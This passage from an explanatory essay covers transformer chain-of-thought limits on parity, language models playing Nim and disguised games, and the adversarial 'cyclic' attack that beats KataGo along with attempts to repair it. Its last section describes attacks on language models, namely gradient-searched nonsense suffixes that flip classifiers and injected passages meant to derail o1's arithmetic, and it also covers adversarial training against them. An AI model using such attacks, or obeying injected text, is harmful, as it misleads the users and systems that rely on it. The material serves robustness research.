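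*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves a general version of this. A transformer can recognise every regular language if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. Parity is an example that needs two states, odd and even. The proof assumes idealised attention and a slightly modified layer normalisation, and it shows that such a transformer exists, not that training would produce it.

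Much shorter chains probably can't compute parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, with hard attention, the chain for parity must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a related result for ordinary attention with fixed numerical precision. If the chain gains only a constant number of steps each time the input's length doubles, the transformer can compute no more than the shallow circuits in Riis's proof, which cannot compute parity.

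These theorems assume that every step is correct, but in practice a long chain is likely to contain mistakes. Suppose a model takes one step for each of n bits and gets one step in a thousand wrong, at random, with each mistake flipping the running parity. The final answer is correct if the number of mistakes is even, which has probability (1 + 0.998ⁿ)/2. That is about 99% for 12 bits, 91% for 100 and 57% for 1,000. Written steps remove Hahn's obstacle, but long inputs remain hard for a model that makes even occasional mistakes.

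### Learning from intermediate answers

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied how transformers learn parity during training. In their task, the label is the parity of some of the input bits, and the learner isn't told which ones. Gradient descent barely helps if the learner gets only final answers. There are exponentially many possible subsets of bits, and their parities are uncorrelated, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is correct. Kim and Suzuki prove that a small worst-case error in the gradient can then prevent any learner from finding the right subset in a limited number of steps.

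They then trained a one-layer transformer on intermediate answers as well. For eight relevant bits, these answers are the parities of four pairs, then of two groups of four, then of all eight. A pair is easy to detect because the parity of the right two bits always matches the intermediate label, while the parity of any other two matches it only half the time. In their analysis, a single gradient update is enough to learn the parity if training also supplies the correct earlier steps.

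The experiments used 100,000 strings of 64 bits. With 32 relevant bits, a model trained only on final answers never did better than a constant guess, and extra layers didn't help. A model trained on intermediate answers while building on its own earlier steps improved on the easy steps but still failed at the last one because its mistakes accumulated. The model succeeded when training supplied the correct earlier steps, or when a filter held back the later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

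Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They derive an upper limit on a transformer's error on new strings. For parity, this limit grows linearly with string length if the model writes out its steps and exponentially if it doesn't. However, a high upper limit doesn't prove that the error is high. They also assume an idealised training method that favours small weights and solutions that tolerate small disturbances.

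Every successful model in Kim and Suzuki's study was trained with the intermediate answers as labels. Self-play in Nim provides only the winner, while human writing contains many worked calculations, which are much closer to those labels. The theory meant to extend the Nim result to language models therefore gives a reason to expect them to do better, if they write out their steps and have learned from text that shows how.

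### Nine models play Nim

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested this in practice. Their program PlyBench lets language models play simple games against opponents of known strength. They sorted nine models into three tiers by their results on public benchmarks:

- **Efficient:** GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS 120B
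- **Intermediate:** GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 122B
- **Frontier:** GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2

All of them worked at high reasoning effort where the provider offers such a setting.

The Nim board had heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and whoever took the last stone lost. This variant, called misère Nim, changes the strategy only at the end. A player still aims to leave a nim-sum of zero, unless the move would leave only single-stone heaps, in which case the player aims to leave an odd number of them. The starting position has a nim-sum of zero, so the second player can always win.

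Each model played 100 games against a perfect opponent and moved first in half of them. Rada and Lisý counted a move as optimal if a perfect player could have chosen it, and ignored positions in which all moves were equally good. A model that moves first against a perfect opponent is in a losing position on every turn, so all the scored moves come from the 50 games in which it moved second.

The three frontier models won all 50 of those games, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5. GPT-5 mini chose an optimal move 99.3% of the time, GPT-OSS 98.0% and GPT-5 nano 95.5%. Even the lowest score is far from the collapse that Zhou and Riis found on larger boards.

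Some of the smaller models look less capable in games against weaker opponents. GPT-5 mini lost 12 of 100 games to an opponent that moved at random, although it had made almost no mistakes against the perfect opponent. It probably started most of those 12 games in a losing position, but a random player seldom keeps an advantage for long, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost none. GPT-5 mini may be weaker in positions that the games against the perfect opponent didn't reach, which would make it more a champion than an expert in Zhou and Riis's terms.

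### The reverse pattern in Connect Four

PlyBench also includes a tree-search opponent without neural networks, which evaluates a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. It lost all 100 games of Nim against Gemini 3.1 Pro, including the 50 it started in a winning position. Rada and Lisý attribute the losses to its budget of 1,000 simulations, which is small for the number of possible moves. Parity is another likely reason, since random play gives little information about who is ahead.

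In Connect Four, the same kind of search, with 5,000 simulations, won all ten of its games against each of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2. The models lasted an average of 10.9, 13.9 and 6.2 moves of their own, respectively, whereas a perfectly played game takes 41 moves by both sides together. All three won every game against the random opponent, so they understood the rules. Ten games per model is a small sample, and a model that would win a quarter of its games over the long run could still lose all ten by chance. But 30 losses in 30 games leave little doubt that the search is stronger than the models as a group.

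Unlike AlphaZero-style programs, the language models played perfectly in the game with a short rule but lost quickly when they had to look ahead and track several threats at once.

Tic-tac-toe fits this explanation, since it has far fewer positions than Connect Four but also depends on threats. GPT-5.4 chose an optimal move 98.1% of the time and GLM-5.2 only 95.7%. When Rada and Lisý raised GPT-5 nano's reasoning effort from low to high, its share of optimal moves rose from 73.1% to 88.0%, but it used about seven times as many tokens.

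### The same games in disguise

Tic-tac-toe and Nim are famous, so the models' training data surely included discussions of them. To see how much this mattered, Rada and Lisý created obfuscated versions of both games.

The least altered version of tic-tac-toe only replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the game's name. In another, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers fit into a 3×3 magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds to 15. A harder version adds five to each number, so the winning total becomes 30. The last version turns the numbers into jumps across a river 15 units wide.

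One disguised version of Nim replaces the heaps with light bulbs that players dim, and another has characters fleeing along the rows of a grid. In the inverse version, players add stones until each heap reaches a target size, and whoever completes the last heap loses. To use the nim-sum, a model must work out how many stones each heap is missing. The table shows the percentage of optimal moves against the perfect opponent for the harder disguised versions.

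| Model | Nim | Inverse Nim | Tic-tac-toe | Total of 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 95.5 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 98.0 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3 | 96.1 | 92.2 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 100 | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
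| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 99.2 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 95.9 |

Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unchanged and conclude that the models reason about the position instead of matching it to memorised ones. That holds for the frontier models but overstates how well some of the others did. On the river story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 made five to seven times as many mistakes as on ordinary tic-tac-toe.

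The models also often recognised the games despite the disguises. Rada and Lisý counted how often the summaries of a model's reasoning mentioned the original game by name. In inverse Nim, most models named it in about 90% of cases or more, and could then use whatever they remembered about Nim. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named it in only 75.7% and 71.3% of cases and still played almost perfectly. This is only weak evidence against pure recall, because a model can recognise a game without naming it.

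### Recalling a rule and finding one

PlyBench's board is also very small. Heaps of up to 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones allow 384 positions, a tenth of the number on Zhou and Riis's smallest board and less than a thousandth of the number on their largest. Each column of the nim-sum has at most four bits, so Hahn's limit, which concerns long inputs, doesn't matter here, and a model that gets one step in a thousand wrong would rarely get the answer wrong. Perfect play on four heaps therefore doesn't show how well a language model would play on 50 heaps.

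It also doesn't show that the models could have discovered the rule. A model that has read Bouton's solution only needs to remember and apply it, which is easier than discovering it, as AlphaZero-style programs had to.

Testing models on several related games helps show whether they only know a rule or can work one out. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaNIM Arena, a benchmark built from impartial games. Five older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to choose a move in positions with a single optimal move. In Fibonacci Nim, a player may take at most twice as many objects as the opponent just took. In Kayles, players knock down pins and can split a row into two separate games. The table shows the percentage of correct moves, first with a standard prompt that alternates reasoning and action, then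 with a method that makes the model describe the game and state a general strategy before it chooses.

| Game | Range across models | Average | Average after stating a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim | 75–99 | 89 | 98 |
| Fibonacci Nim | 33–42 | 37 | 47 |
| Kayles | 1–57 | 27 | 40 |
| Chomp | 5–40 | 18 | 24 |

The models did well at Nim, the most famous of the games, and badly at related games. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a strategy raised its score on Nim from 75% to 100%, which suggests that it had learned the rule but wasn't applying it. Asking for a strategy helped least in Chomp, which has no simple general strategy to recall. Difficulty could explain part of the pattern, because the optimal moves in Kayles and Chomp take more work to calculate than a nim-sum. Most of these models also predate the reasoning models in PlyBench, which might do much better.

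*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) had three small models play Nim against themselves, with each side receiving the game in one of eight languages. In Arabic and Hebrew, Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 mentioned the Nim strategy much less often, found the best first move less often and won fewer games. Most of the remaining mentions came from the few games in which the model had switched to a Latin script while reasoning. Because the stones and the rules were the same in every language, these two models seem to retrieve the strategy from memory, less reliably in some languages than in others. General weakness in Arabic and Hebrew probably also contributes to the difference. The third model, Gemma 4, played almost equally well in all eight languages.

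A language model can still turn experience into a rule in a way that AlphaZero can't. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5 nano review each tic-tac-toe game it finished and judge every move. After every 20 games, it wrote about 20 general rules to use in later games. Its weights never changed. After 100 games, it drew 86.8% of its games against a perfect opponent, compared with 82.6% for a version that kept the reviews but wrote no rules. The gain is modest, and the model already knew how to play tic-tac-toe, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could discover something like the nim-sum this way.

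A better test would use an impartial game with an unpublished rule, increase the number of heaps until the models fail, and forbid code. If accuracy fell as the written calculation grew longer, errors in individual steps would be the likely cause. If the models also failed on small boards but recovered once the prompt stated the rule, they would share AlphaZero's difficulty in discovering it.

### What this predicts about mathematics

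The Nim results narrow the scope of John Timmer's worry that the blind spots of game-playing programs extend to mathematics. A model that knows a method and writes out its steps can apply an exact rule, as the frontier models did in Nim. Long calculations remain risky because one mistake can make the answer wrong. PlyBench also does not show how well models do when they must find the method themselves.

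Tools reduce the problem of careless steps, because a model can use a program for long calculations. Someone who only needs the answer has no reason to care whether the model or the program did the arithmetic, but a correct answer obtained this way is little evidence of what the network itself has learned.

Proofs are harder to check than final answers, and one false step can invalidate a long proof. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, the program finds such errors, much as a player can find a wrong move in Nim by calculating the nim-sum. A mathematician has to look for errors in an ordinary prose proof by reading it or translating it into Lean.

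## Go: superhuman programs that lose to one strange pattern

Zhou and Riis's Nim program was tiny, so its failures may be weak evidence about the best game-playing networks. KataGo's failures are harder to dismiss because it is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far above human level. Volunteers have kept its training going since 2020. A certain kind of opponent can still make it lose an enormous group of stones that almost any amateur would have saved.

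### Capture, liberties and living groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. The empty points next to a stone, along the lines, are its liberties. A lone stone away from the edge has four. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties, so a lone pair away from the edge has six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari.

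A group is safe, or alive, if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in either eye has no liberties while the other eye is open. A surrounded group that can't make two eyes is dead, unless it captures some of the stones around it first. Two opposing groups often race to fill each other's liberties, and the one with more liberties usually wins, so players judge a race largely by counting empty points.

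In the cyclic attack, the adversary first places a group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere until the adversary captures it. The player who controls more of the board wins, so losing such a large group normally decides the game. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows full games with this attack.

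### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found this attack by training a program to beat KataGo. The adversary is built like AlphaZero, but it trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own side of each game. An AlphaZero-style search normally predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own policy network. Here that would model the wrong player, so the adversary's search used KataGo's policy network instead. The researchers let the adversary run KataGo's network on any position but gave it no direct access to the network's weights.

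An adversary network that starts with random weights loses every game to KataGo, so it learns very little from the results alone. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo that used no search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary trained this way exploited how the game ends. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo trained on, any stones still on the board count, including ones human players would agree are dead. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the territory no longer counted for KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's own.

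A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped the trick, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers then repeated the training against the patched version, and the adversary learned to capture rings. Training this cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), about 14% of what they estimate KataGo's training took. It also beat KataGo without the patch, as the table shows. One visit is one walk through KataGo's search tree.

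| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall in the attack's win rate from 97.3% to 72% is too large to be chance. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still wins most games.

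KataGo's predictions suggest why search helps so slowly. For most of a lost game, it rates its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Search can correct the value network only by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly. Capturing a ring with ten liberties takes ten moves by the attacker, with nine replies by KataGo in between, so the capture is 19 moves ahead. Until the search gets close to the capture, almost every position it examines looks won for KataGo.

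The adversary's training took a lot of computing, 14 per cent as much as KataGo's, but didn't make it a stronger Go player than KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary easily, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateurs. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits per move didn't help it, which suggests that it doesn't win by reading further ahead.

### Other programs and human players

The cyclic adversary was trained only against KataGo, and its search modeled every opponent's replies as KataGo's. It still won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it would be expected to win almost no games against either program.

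People who understood the pattern did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unaffiliated with the team. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

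These wins show that many Go programs share the weakness and that the attack is a general idea, not a memorised sequence of moves. Finding the attack took thousands of GPU-days and access to KataGo's network, but a good player needed only some game records to copy it.

### Three attempts at a repair

David Wu, KataGo's lead developer, started adding the pattern to the program's training in December 2022. KataGo began 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary was winning about 6% of games against KataGo without search and none of 50 against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

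In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested Wu's defence on later networks and built two of their own. In the first, repeated adversarial training, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this cycle nine times. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

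| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
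| KataGo after nine cycles | Cyclic, last of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine cycles | Cyclic, last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine cycles | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine cycles | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the attacker started from. Tseng and colleagues' estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher than Wang and colleagues' estimate, so they put the original cyclic adversary's share at about 10%, not 14%.

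The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one stone back. Go's superko rule forbids recreating an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary arranges the stones so that superko forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko, and its network receives a list of the moves that superko currently forbids.

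Wu examined the network's raw output in these positions and found that its predictions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. The same shape is common in ordinary games and usually harmless there, so his best guess is that the network learned to treat it as harmless everywhere. The trick takes only two or three moves, which would explain why the gift attack weakens faster than the cyclic attacks as visit counts rise.

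In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network still lost to another cyclic adversary, which builds longer and bigger rings. This adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with a different adversary's 27% against the December network. The increase doesn't show that KataGo had become weaker, because each win rate reflects only what one attacker found.

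Repeated adversarial training produced a similar result on a larger scale. In each cycle, KataGo played 18% of its games against the newest adversary and soon beat it more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The next adversary found a new kind of ring. The rings differed in size, location and especially the stones inside them. Human players find these differences minor and can defend against all the variants about equally well.

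Tseng and colleagues tested the final program more fairly by training an adversary that had seen none of the intermediate versions. They started it from an early network that didn't yet use rings, but it still learned the cyclic attack. Its version is called the "atari attack" because it leaves many stones in atari while its opponent forms a long, thin ring. The adversary's win rate fell from 81% when the final program searched with 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and more training didn't raise it. Repeated training combined with a moderate search was therefore an effective defence against this adversary, but it was much less effective against the last adversary of the series.

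The repair also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the version that had gone through nine cycles. The attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side, so adding more cycles would take a lot of compute.

These results count against the claim that fine-tuning removes a failure, since close variants of the ring still worked and an opponent starting from scratch found the attack again. Training did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues point out that defending against any single known attack is easy. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness, if researchers find a faster way to generate them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while it is under attack. The last idea addresses a disadvantage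 KataGo had in these experiments. It never changed between games, whereas a person who had lost a ring this way would probably not allow it again the next day.

### What the transformer result says about architecture

Wu had proposed that convolution was the cause. A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information from one end of a large group must pass through many layers to reach the other. In Wu's account, the network counts liberties stone by stone. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the subtotal from one side and passes the sum to the other side.

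This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, because information about each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, the same information arrives from both directions and may go round again, so the network would count the liberty several times and overestimate how safe the ring is.

Some evidence suggests that the closed ring itself causes KataGo's errors. Wu found that KataGo usually judged a position correctly once he edited the stones to break the ring, even if the group inside was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The network's internal activity was similar for both until the 26th layer, where a few channels diverged sharply. Training against the attack changed the same channels. Both results are consistent with the idea that the network counts liberties twice, but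 neither shows that it does.

Convolution does not seem to be the whole cause, because a transformer has the same weakness. Its attention connects any two points on the board directly, so it doesn't need to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer using only its own self-play games. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. At twice that many visits, it still lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

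So convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, although it may still contribute. The transformer had only about a fortieth as much training as the 2022 KataGo network, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. Most of the compute included in the table's 467% figure went into the original adversary. Adapting it to the transformer took roughly 410 GPU-days, less than the 563 that the transformer itself needed.

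Architecture seems to affect how often the attack succeeds. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. In a test based on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games with rings, ResTNet lowered the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also raised accuracy at recognising ladders, chases that run diagonally across the board, from 59.15% to 80.01%. But the test used an existing adversary, and KataGo's own defences also looked effective until someone trained a new adversary against them.

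The transformer design, which language models also use, evidently doesn't protect a network from such a blind spot. But language models may be less prone to it. Since convolution alone no longer explains the blind spot, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause, and language models get most of their knowledge from human text.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, announced in 2026 that it had switched to KataGo's new transformer network and saw "fewer misreads in complicated fights". According to an update of 15 September 2026 on KataGo's training site, the main training run now uses transformer models too. Better analysis of ordinary games is little evidence that the new networks can withstand an opponent that searches for their weaknesses. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from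 May 2024, so it is not known whether the new ones can survive a freshly trained adversary. The new networks are far stronger than the 16-layer transformer, and KataGo's training has included ring positions for years, but the 2024 network was also trained on such positions.

### Why self-play leaves the gap open

The other half of Wu's explanation, which doesn't depend on convolution, is that large rings of the dangerous kind are rare. He estimates that they occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. Even a network that misjudged every one of them would make the mistake too rarely for training to do much to correct it.

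Self-play can expose the weakness, as Sutskever's argument suggests it should, only if one of the two players discovers it first. A program tries to capture a ring only if it rates surrounding it as worthwhile, and a copy of KataGo rates the ring as safe, just as KataGo does. So neither side attacks the ring, and their games don't show that it can be captured. An adversary trained against a frozen KataGo has a different network and is rewarded for any mistake it can provoke.

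The rarity of large rings can't fully explain the weakness, because human players rarely see them either. KataGo has started a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with such patterns, which is more often than they occur naturally. Its evaluation of many rings improved quickly after that, but new variants still beat it.

Wu argues that "a ring" covers a huge number of different situations. The ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also be racing against other groups outside it. Six such features with three possibilities each would give 729 combinations. Ordinary races are just as varied, but self-play produces them in large numbers, and what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. A human player has less to transfer, because counting the empty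 points around a group works the same way whatever its shape.

The weakness therefore seems to require both a shortage of examples and a failure to generalise from the few there are. Adding ring positions to the training reduces the shortage, which may be why it works against known rings but not new ones. Similarly, the Nim program's worst mistakes on five heaps came in positions that good play from the start never reaches. To separate the two causes in Go, researchers could train several networks from scratch with different shares of ring positions and test each on kinds of ring it had never seen.

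### Frequent positions and larger networks

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, provide wider evidence that frequency governs what these programs learn. They studied small AlphaZero-style programs in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers. When they ranked board positions by how often they occurred, the frequency of the position in place n was roughly proportional to

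1/n^α

with α between about 0.8 and 1. This is Zipf's law, which also describes the frequency of words in a language.

The law follows largely from the way games branch. Suppose that every position allows seven moves and that players choose at random. The opening position occurs in every game, each of the seven positions after one move occurs in 1/7 of games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves occurs in 1/49 of games. Those 49 positions rank 9th to 57th in frequency. Frequency is therefore roughly inversely proportional to rank, even without any strategy.

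Neumann and Gros took their theory of learning from work on language models. It assumes that a network learns separate skills in order of frequency and that each skill uses up the same amount of its capacity. A larger network gets further down the list. If it has learned the first n skills, the remaining error comes from the rest, and its size is proportional to

Σ 1/k^α for all k > n, or roughly n^(1 − α)

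This shrinks as the network grows only if α is greater than 1. The values of α measured during training were mostly below 1, so the formula doesn't apply literally to these games.

The predicted order of learning carries over better. In Connect Four, the value network was most accurate on the most frequent positions, although these come early in the game and are the hardest to solve. It did worse on rare positions, which a conventional solver needed far less time to solve. Such a network can therefore do badly on an easy position if that position is rare. The same mismatch makes KataGo's mistakes look odd to people, since an amateur can see at once that the ring is in danger.

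Larger networks in this study were usually stronger players, but in Oware and checkers the trend reversed beyond a certain size. In both games, players capture pieces until few remain, so many different games end in the same nearly empty positions, which become very frequent. In Oware, the larger networks were better at predicting results from these endings but worse at predicting them from openings. The largest network improved on openings at first, then lost some of that ability later in training. This was a bad tradeoff, because a short search can usually solve an ending with few pieces, while a poor opening can lose the game.

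Neumann and Gros suggest that the networks retain endings because the training labels for them hardly change. The outcome of a late position is already settled, whereas the label for an opening position shifts as the program's play improves. They present this as a hypothesis, and leaving all late positions out of the training did not fix the problem. The hypothesis also does not explain KataGo's weakness with rings, because Go games end with a full board rather than a small set of recurring positions, and the study did not test any program against an adversary.

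It does weaken the reply that scale alone removes such limits, because the training data determines what extra capacity is used for, and that isn't always what the player needs. Learning in order of frequency is also a more plausible common limit for games and language than convolution or self-play, since the theory began with text. Language models should then do worst on rare material, but a corpus written by millions of people contains many things that a program playing against itself would never try.

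## Adversarial inputs to language models

An adversarial input is one designed to make a model fail, and it usually wouldn't trouble a person. The ring of stones that defeats KataGo is an example. For a language model, an adversarial input could be an email with a few meaningless words at the end. Language models learn from much more varied material than KataGo, so fewer inputs should be new to them, but they may still answer badly when an input is chosen to cause trouble.

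Researchers have repeatedly defeated the safety training of leading language models. But people often disagree about whether an answer breaks a safety rule. Ordinary tasks with a known answer, such as recognising spam or solving school mathematics, therefore allow a fairer comparison with Go.

### Larger models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examines whether larger language models are harder to fool. Two of the researchers, Tseng and Gleave, also worked on the KataGo attacks. The team tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned each model to choose between two labels. Two of the six tasks were recognising spam and telling whether a film review was positive. Two used people's comparisons of chatbot replies, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The other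 two were judging whether two strings were identical and whether one word was longer than another.

The main attack adds ten tokens to the end of the text. It starts with arbitrary tokens and replaces them one at a time, using the network's gradient to find replacements that make the wrong label more likely. The network's weights, which gradients are used to adjust during training, stay fixed. The success rate covers only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

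The table shows three of the tasks for the Pythia models. The researchers chose a different attack strength for each task, so success rates can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Accuracy without attack, smallest model | Accuracy without attack, largest model | Attack success as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.1% | 95.5% | Falls from almost 100% to below 20% |
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | Rises between 124 million and 6.7 billion weights |
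| Word length | 87.6% | 96.0% | No clear change |

The largest model was much better than the smallest at comparing word lengths but no harder to fool. Wang and colleagues drew the same distinction between capability and robustness in Go. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. Size alone is therefore an unreliable defence, at least up to 14 billion weights.

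### Training against the attack

Howe and colleagues then tried adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 more texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas KataGo became worse at ordinary Go after nine cycles of such training. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

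The protection also worked against a weaker attack that builds its ending token by token, but it was less reliable when the researchers moved the added tokens. When the tokens came nine tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although the researchers ran this compute-heavy test only once for each model. The position of the nonsense would make little difference to a person, just as the kind of ring they have to defend makes little difference to human Go players.

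The researchers also compared the costs of attack and defence. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For a model of a given size, they found roughly

A ∝ Dˢ, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, doubling the compute used for defence would raise the compute needed for an attack by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more often. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested. But with the same compute used for defence, larger models took more compute to attack, and if that trend continues, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending. This extrapolates from fairly small models and one method of defence.

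Attacks on models without adversarial training took little compute. One attack on a Pythia spam classifier succeeded half the time using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute per email. After adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as pretraining, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. KataGo's cyclic adversary needed a far larger share of its victim's training compute, but it could then win game after game. The attack on Pythia, by contrast, has to search for new tokens for every email.

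### More thinking and more search

Longer reasoning can also make a reasoning model more resistant to attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They did not train the models against the attacks and varied only the amount of computation used for reasoning.

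In the mathematical tests, the prompt contained a marked passage that the model was told to ignore, followed by a problem. The attacker wrote the passage to try to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a language model wrote the passage, was told how the attempt had failed, and tried again up to 25 times.

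For any fixed effort by the attacker, the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. One prompt contained 22 examples that all gave the answer 42. The model's chain of thought mentioned following the pattern, but then identified the examples as part of the passage it had to ignore and correctly calculated 66 × 53 = 3,498. A little extra reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first, probably because a model has to solve the problem before it can return an attacker's target such as seven times the correct answer.

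More search helped KataGo much less than more reasoning helped language models, because search mostly applies the same mistaken value network to more positions. A language model can use its chain of thought to return to the instructions or check a calculation in another way.

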